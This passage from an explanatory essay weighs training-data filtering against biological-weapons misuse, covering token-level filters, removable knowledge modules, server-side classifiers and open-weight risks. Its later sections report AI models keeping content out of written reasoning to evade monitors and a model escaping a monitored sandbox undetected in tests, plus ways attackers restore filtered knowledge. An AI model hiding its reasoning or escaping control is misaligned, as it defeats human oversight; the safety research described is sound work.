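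This is good evidence against halving the data, but much weaker evidence against filtering. Suppose a fact appears in 20 documents and a developer drops half of all documents at random. About ten will remain, and the chance of losing all 20 is roughly one in a million. A filter that looks for the fact could remove all 20 while leaving nearly everything else in place. O'Brien and colleagues' very light filter had a large effect despite removing very few documents, so which documents a developer removes matters far more than how many.

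The comparison is also less clean than Anthropic's, because gpt-oss and o4-mini are different models with similar general scores. Wallace and colleagues mention only one difference in biology training, the halved datasets, so the result doesn't show what the GPT-4o filters achieved. They also see a possible advantage in this result. If removing biology data made so little difference, attackers may not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more of it.

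Outsiders can rarely answer such questions. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, complain that developers often don't report how much data they filtered. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune (2025) that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about training, partly because of competition and copyright.

### Removing words instead of documents

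If an article about hydroponic farming mentions a disease in one sentence, a filter that works on whole documents must either keep that sentence or discard the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. Their classifier used the surrounding text, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security.

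Rathi and Radford couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In one version, the medical words stayed in the training text, but the model wasn't trained to predict them. In a stricter version, they replaced the words with a blank marker.

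Researchers measured how well models trained on filtered data predicted the text of medical articles, then estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to do equally well. For the largest model, the stricter filtering method produced a 7,000-fold slowdown, meaning that an unfiltered model could match its predictions with one seven-thousandth of the training computation. Filtering whole documents produced a slowdown of only about 30-fold. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

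These figures may be easier to picture as model sizes. Under the training recipe that Rathi and Radford followed, computation grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters, so a 30-fold slowdown makes a filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters about as good at medicine as an unfiltered one with 330 million. A 7,000-fold slowdown makes it about as good as an unfiltered one with 21 million. That is smaller than any model they list, so the 7,000-fold figure seems to depend on extending a trend line beyond the data.

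The difference between the methods was also much smaller on exams, where models trained with either kind of filtering scored close to chance on two sets of medical questions. Removing tokens had more effect on answers to everyday health questions, which became about ten times less likely to be correct; one filtered model said that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

Rathi and Radford didn't test the models on questions about a medical paper supplied in context, but their results give a hint of how the models would do. The filtered models were very bad at predicting the next word of a medical article, even with the preceding text in context. When a question contained medical terms, they could repeat the terms but almost always misused them. With such a broad filter, *r* may be well below 1, at least for small models, because a model that has never seen most of the vocabulary will struggle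 with the paper. O'Brien and colleagues' filter left in far more of the surrounding science.

Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in larger models, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from a few that a search tool puts in its context. Their largest model is far too small to show whether this happens, and they call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

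Filtering also held up better than unlearning when the models were retrained on medical text. A model trained with the stricter token filter needed about 13 times as much retraining data to catch up with the unfiltered model as one that had unlearned medicine through RMU.

### Filters for biological sequences

Some AI models train on DNA or protein sequences instead of text. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* that brief further training on some of these viruses also improved the model's predictions for close relatives it hadn't seen, but much less for more distant ones. Even without retraining, the model's internal activity contained some useful information.

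The model was still a poor predictor. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson report a correlation of only about 0.2 between its predictions and the measured effects of mutations, which they consider far too low for reliable misuse. The result mainly concerns whether the model can fill a gap from related material. It doesn't show how a language model would use a scientific paper.

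Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that filtering works less well on niche scientific topics than on whole fields. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concludes that filtering seems more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviors. But a broad filter also deprives legitimate users of more knowledge.

### Knowledge in a removable module

A filtered model has the same gaps for every user. A developer that wants one version that knows virology and another that doesn't normally has to train two models, which is extremely expensive at the frontier. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a possible alternative called GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules), which the consultancy AE Studio developed with Anthropic in 2026.

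GRAM adds neurons to every layer of the model and groups them into modules, one for each sensitive subject. Training on ordinary text works as usual. Training on virology text can use the model's general knowledge but changes only the virology module. The developer can later delete that module, which should remove most of what the model learned from the virology text. Because each module can be kept or deleted, four modules give 2⁴ = 16 possible versions of the model from one training run.

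The researchers tried this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an obscure programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, and the knowledge was about as hard to restore with a small amount of retraining. This held for seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the difference between having a module and not having it grew with model size.

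These tests measured how well the model predicts text, so they don't show whether it can complete a real task. Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any of its products, and it warns that some sensitive knowledge may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate them.

GRAM makes filtering more flexible, but there is no reason to expect it to protect against documents supplied in context. If a model without its virology module resembles a filtered model, it should read a virology paper about as well as a filtered model does. In the formula, GRAM makes a given *f* easier to achieve but leaves *d* and *r* unchanged.

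### Wei and O'Brien

In early 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had decided that filtering was the wrong approach for chemical and biological weapons. He granted that if a model really can't help people build them, its developer doesn't have to worry about users getting around its refusals or thieves stealing its weights.

But Wei said removing only text directly about weapons had fairly small effects. Filtering more broadly gave mixed results, and he thought effective filtering would probably remove so much chemistry and biology that the model would become much less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to become less effective as models did more of their own research with tools. Anthropic had tried filtering data that would help with this, but Wei said it still didn't provide enough assurance. The company preferred classifiers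 that block dangerous conversations, partly because it can update them when someone finds a new way around them.

This sounds quite different from Chen and colleagues' optimistic report a few months earlier, but the two may be compatible. A fall of 2.9 points on a multiple-choice test is small in absolute terms, but it is a third of the model's margin over chance. Wei may also have meant later experiments, since he didn't say which ones he had in mind.

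O'Brien welcomed the account but wanted to see the evidence. He asked how sophisticated the filter had been, how much related knowledge the model had lost, and whether Anthropic had replaced the filtered text with safe text from nearby subjects. In his own project, that replacement had prevented most of the damage to the model's knowledge of ordinary biology. He also asked whether the company had used textbook-style questions or realistic tasks, and whether it had run all of these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

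He also disagreed about how much filtering would harm science. Most people who use a chatbot don't need advanced virology. A developer could give nearly everyone a filtered model and give registered biologists a second version trained on the missing material. This would help if the people most likely to misuse the model are members of the public and only a small group of specialists need the knowledge.

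O'Brien's questions are reasonable, because nobody outside Anthropic can tell without published results whether filtering failed or the company tried a poor version of it. But part of Wei's argument doesn't depend on those results. Even a perfect filter doesn't change *d* or *r*, and better search can only increase them. The disagreement is about how useful a filter is when the model can look things up, and which models need one.

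O'Brien argued that Wei's preferred alternative isn't available for open-weight models. A classifier that runs on Anthropic's servers can't protect a model that runs on someone else's computer.

By autumn 2026, O'Brien had become much less confident. In his later post, he warned that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, because attackers can retrain them or provide the information in context. He worried that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution, and thought his paper might have made it look too promising. In 2025, he had given some weight to the objection that people with a search tool could manage without the model. He now considers that a mistake of the chatbot era, because AI agents help him enormously with his experiments even though he can write the code himself.

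One person's experience with programming is a good reason not to assume that a model adds nothing for someone who already has the knowledge, though it doesn't measure uplift in biology. O'Brien now wants developers to find ways to stop open-weight models from learning dangerous subjects or reasoning about them in context. He thinks this will take new science, not just larger versions of existing methods.

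### Models on a company's servers

When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can guard against hazardous documents without changing the weights. Anthropic, for example, has classifiers that screen its models' inputs and outputs. If a user attaches a hazardous paper, an input classifier can examine it before the model answers. An output classifier can then block a dangerous answer, whether the information came from the paper or from the weights.

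The developer can also control the documents it supplies. O'Brien and colleagues suggested, for instance, limiting a sensitive database to trusted users. Rathi and Radford propose offering a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to approved users. They think a developer could add the missing subject to the filtered model without training from scratch, although this would still be expensive for an attacker. Neither arrangement stops users from attaching their own papers, so the public model would still need classifiers.

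If the classifiers are necessary anyway, filtering may seem pointless. It is useful mainly when the classifiers fail. Suppose they miss 5% of dangerous requests, and filtering prevents half of those from getting a useful answer. The share that succeeds falls from 5% to 2.5%. (This assumes that the two safeguards fail independently. If the requests that get past the classifiers are mostly the ones with good documents attached, the filter will add less.)

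Classifiers can also be off. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in its report for the period up to July 2026 that its classifiers for biological weapons had not been running for 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, and the number of chats doesn't show how many were dangerous. Still, filtering hazardous knowledge out of the training data gives protection that doesn't depend on a classifier being switched on.

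Filtering can even make refusals more reliable. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions but answer others. The model with the strictest token filter refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, but did not refuse ordinary questions noticeably more often. This is probably because a model can easily separate words it has learned from words it hasn't. Filtering whole documents worked less well, since the model trained that way refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

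### Models anyone can download

None of these outside safeguards works once a developer releases a model's weights. Casper and colleagues point out that users can switch off any filter that comes with the model, and that the developer can't see how they use it. The developer also can't withdraw the model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company couldn't do the same with gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

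| Safeguard | On the developer's servers | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Screening prompts and attached documents | Works, with errors | Users can switch it off |
| Screening answers | Works, with errors | Users can switch it off |
| Restricted database for approved users | Works for the developer's own documents | Users can connect any documents they have |
| Full version for approved users | Works while the weights stay private | Anyone can copy and share the full version |
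| Data filtering | Removes knowledge, but not the ability to read | The same, until someone retrains the model |

Filtering matters most for open-weight models, where other safeguards give the least support. An attacker must at least find the missing material, but someone who already has it can give it to the model without any screening. Circuit-breaking doesn't solve this problem, because it failed when O'Brien and colleagues combined retraining with supplied text.

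Some developers of open-weight models haven't tried subject-specific filters yet. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the company's first open-weight model, which has 501 billion parameters. Before training, the company filtered out personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content. It plans to add more specific filters for individual harms.

Reflection AI rates Beam as a limited biological risk, partly by comparing it with other open-weight models. On SecureBio's molecular biology test, Beam scored 48.5%, above the human expert reference of 33%. But seven of the 12 other models scored higher, with Kimi K3 the highest at 59.3%. If more knowledgeable models are already available, releasing another model may add little risk.

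For the same reason, one developer's filtering gives limited protection. If Beam had a perfect biology filter, an attacker who wanted biological knowledge could use Kimi K3 instead. A filter on one open-weight model therefore protects much better when comparable models have one too, or when the filtered model is well ahead of the others. In the second case, though, supplied documents are especially important, because a very capable model that has never read about a subject might get more out of a paper than a weaker model that has read about it.

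### Would an ignorant model be easier to catch?

Rathi and Radford answer their own warning about search by arguing that even if a large filtered model could work with a few examples, it would have to reason at length about the unfamiliar subject. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a classifier could read that text. It would have less to read from a model that already knew the answer, which might give it in one line.

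This depends on models continuing to need written reasoning for hard problems. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* warned that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind the warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that some were weakening faster than expected.

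According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when told to.

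However, mathematics is probably the wrong subject for a direct comparison. GPT-6 Astra was trained on an enormous amount of mathematics, and that practice may be why it can do so much without writing. A filtered model would have had no such practice in the missing subject, so it might need to write down steps that an unfiltered model could skip. AISI's results also partly favor Rathi and Radford's position, because models still had difficulty keeping content out of their reasoning when that reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. If filtering forces a model to reason at such length, a monitor should have a good chance of noticing.

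A good document could make that reasoning unnecessary. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions from an abstract without writing any reasoning. If a user supplies a document that states the answer, the model may therefore produce no long reasoning for a monitor to read. Rathi and Radford's argument is more plausible when the document is only partly relevant and the model has to adapt it.

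An attached document also helps the monitor, because a hazardous paper makes the subject of a short question that might otherwise be ambiguous much clearer, even if the model answers immediately. When an agent finds the paper itself, its searches and the pages it opens can also reveal the subject. Monitoring this material would work equally well for an unfiltered model.

Monitoring actions alone has become harder too, at least in simulations. AISI told models to try to escape a restricted computer environment while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed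 the most complicated actions, so a task that takes many visible steps is still easier to catch than one that takes a few.

Nobody seems to have tested whether filtering makes a model's reasoning longer or easier to monitor. Researchers could start with a harmless subject by using Rathi and Radford's medical models, though they would need larger versions. They could give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same medical papers and problems, then compare how much each wrote and how often a monitor recognized the subject. Even a clear advantage for the filtered model would help only where someone monitors the reasoning. A person who runs an open-weight model at home can let it reason for as long as necessary without any monitoring.
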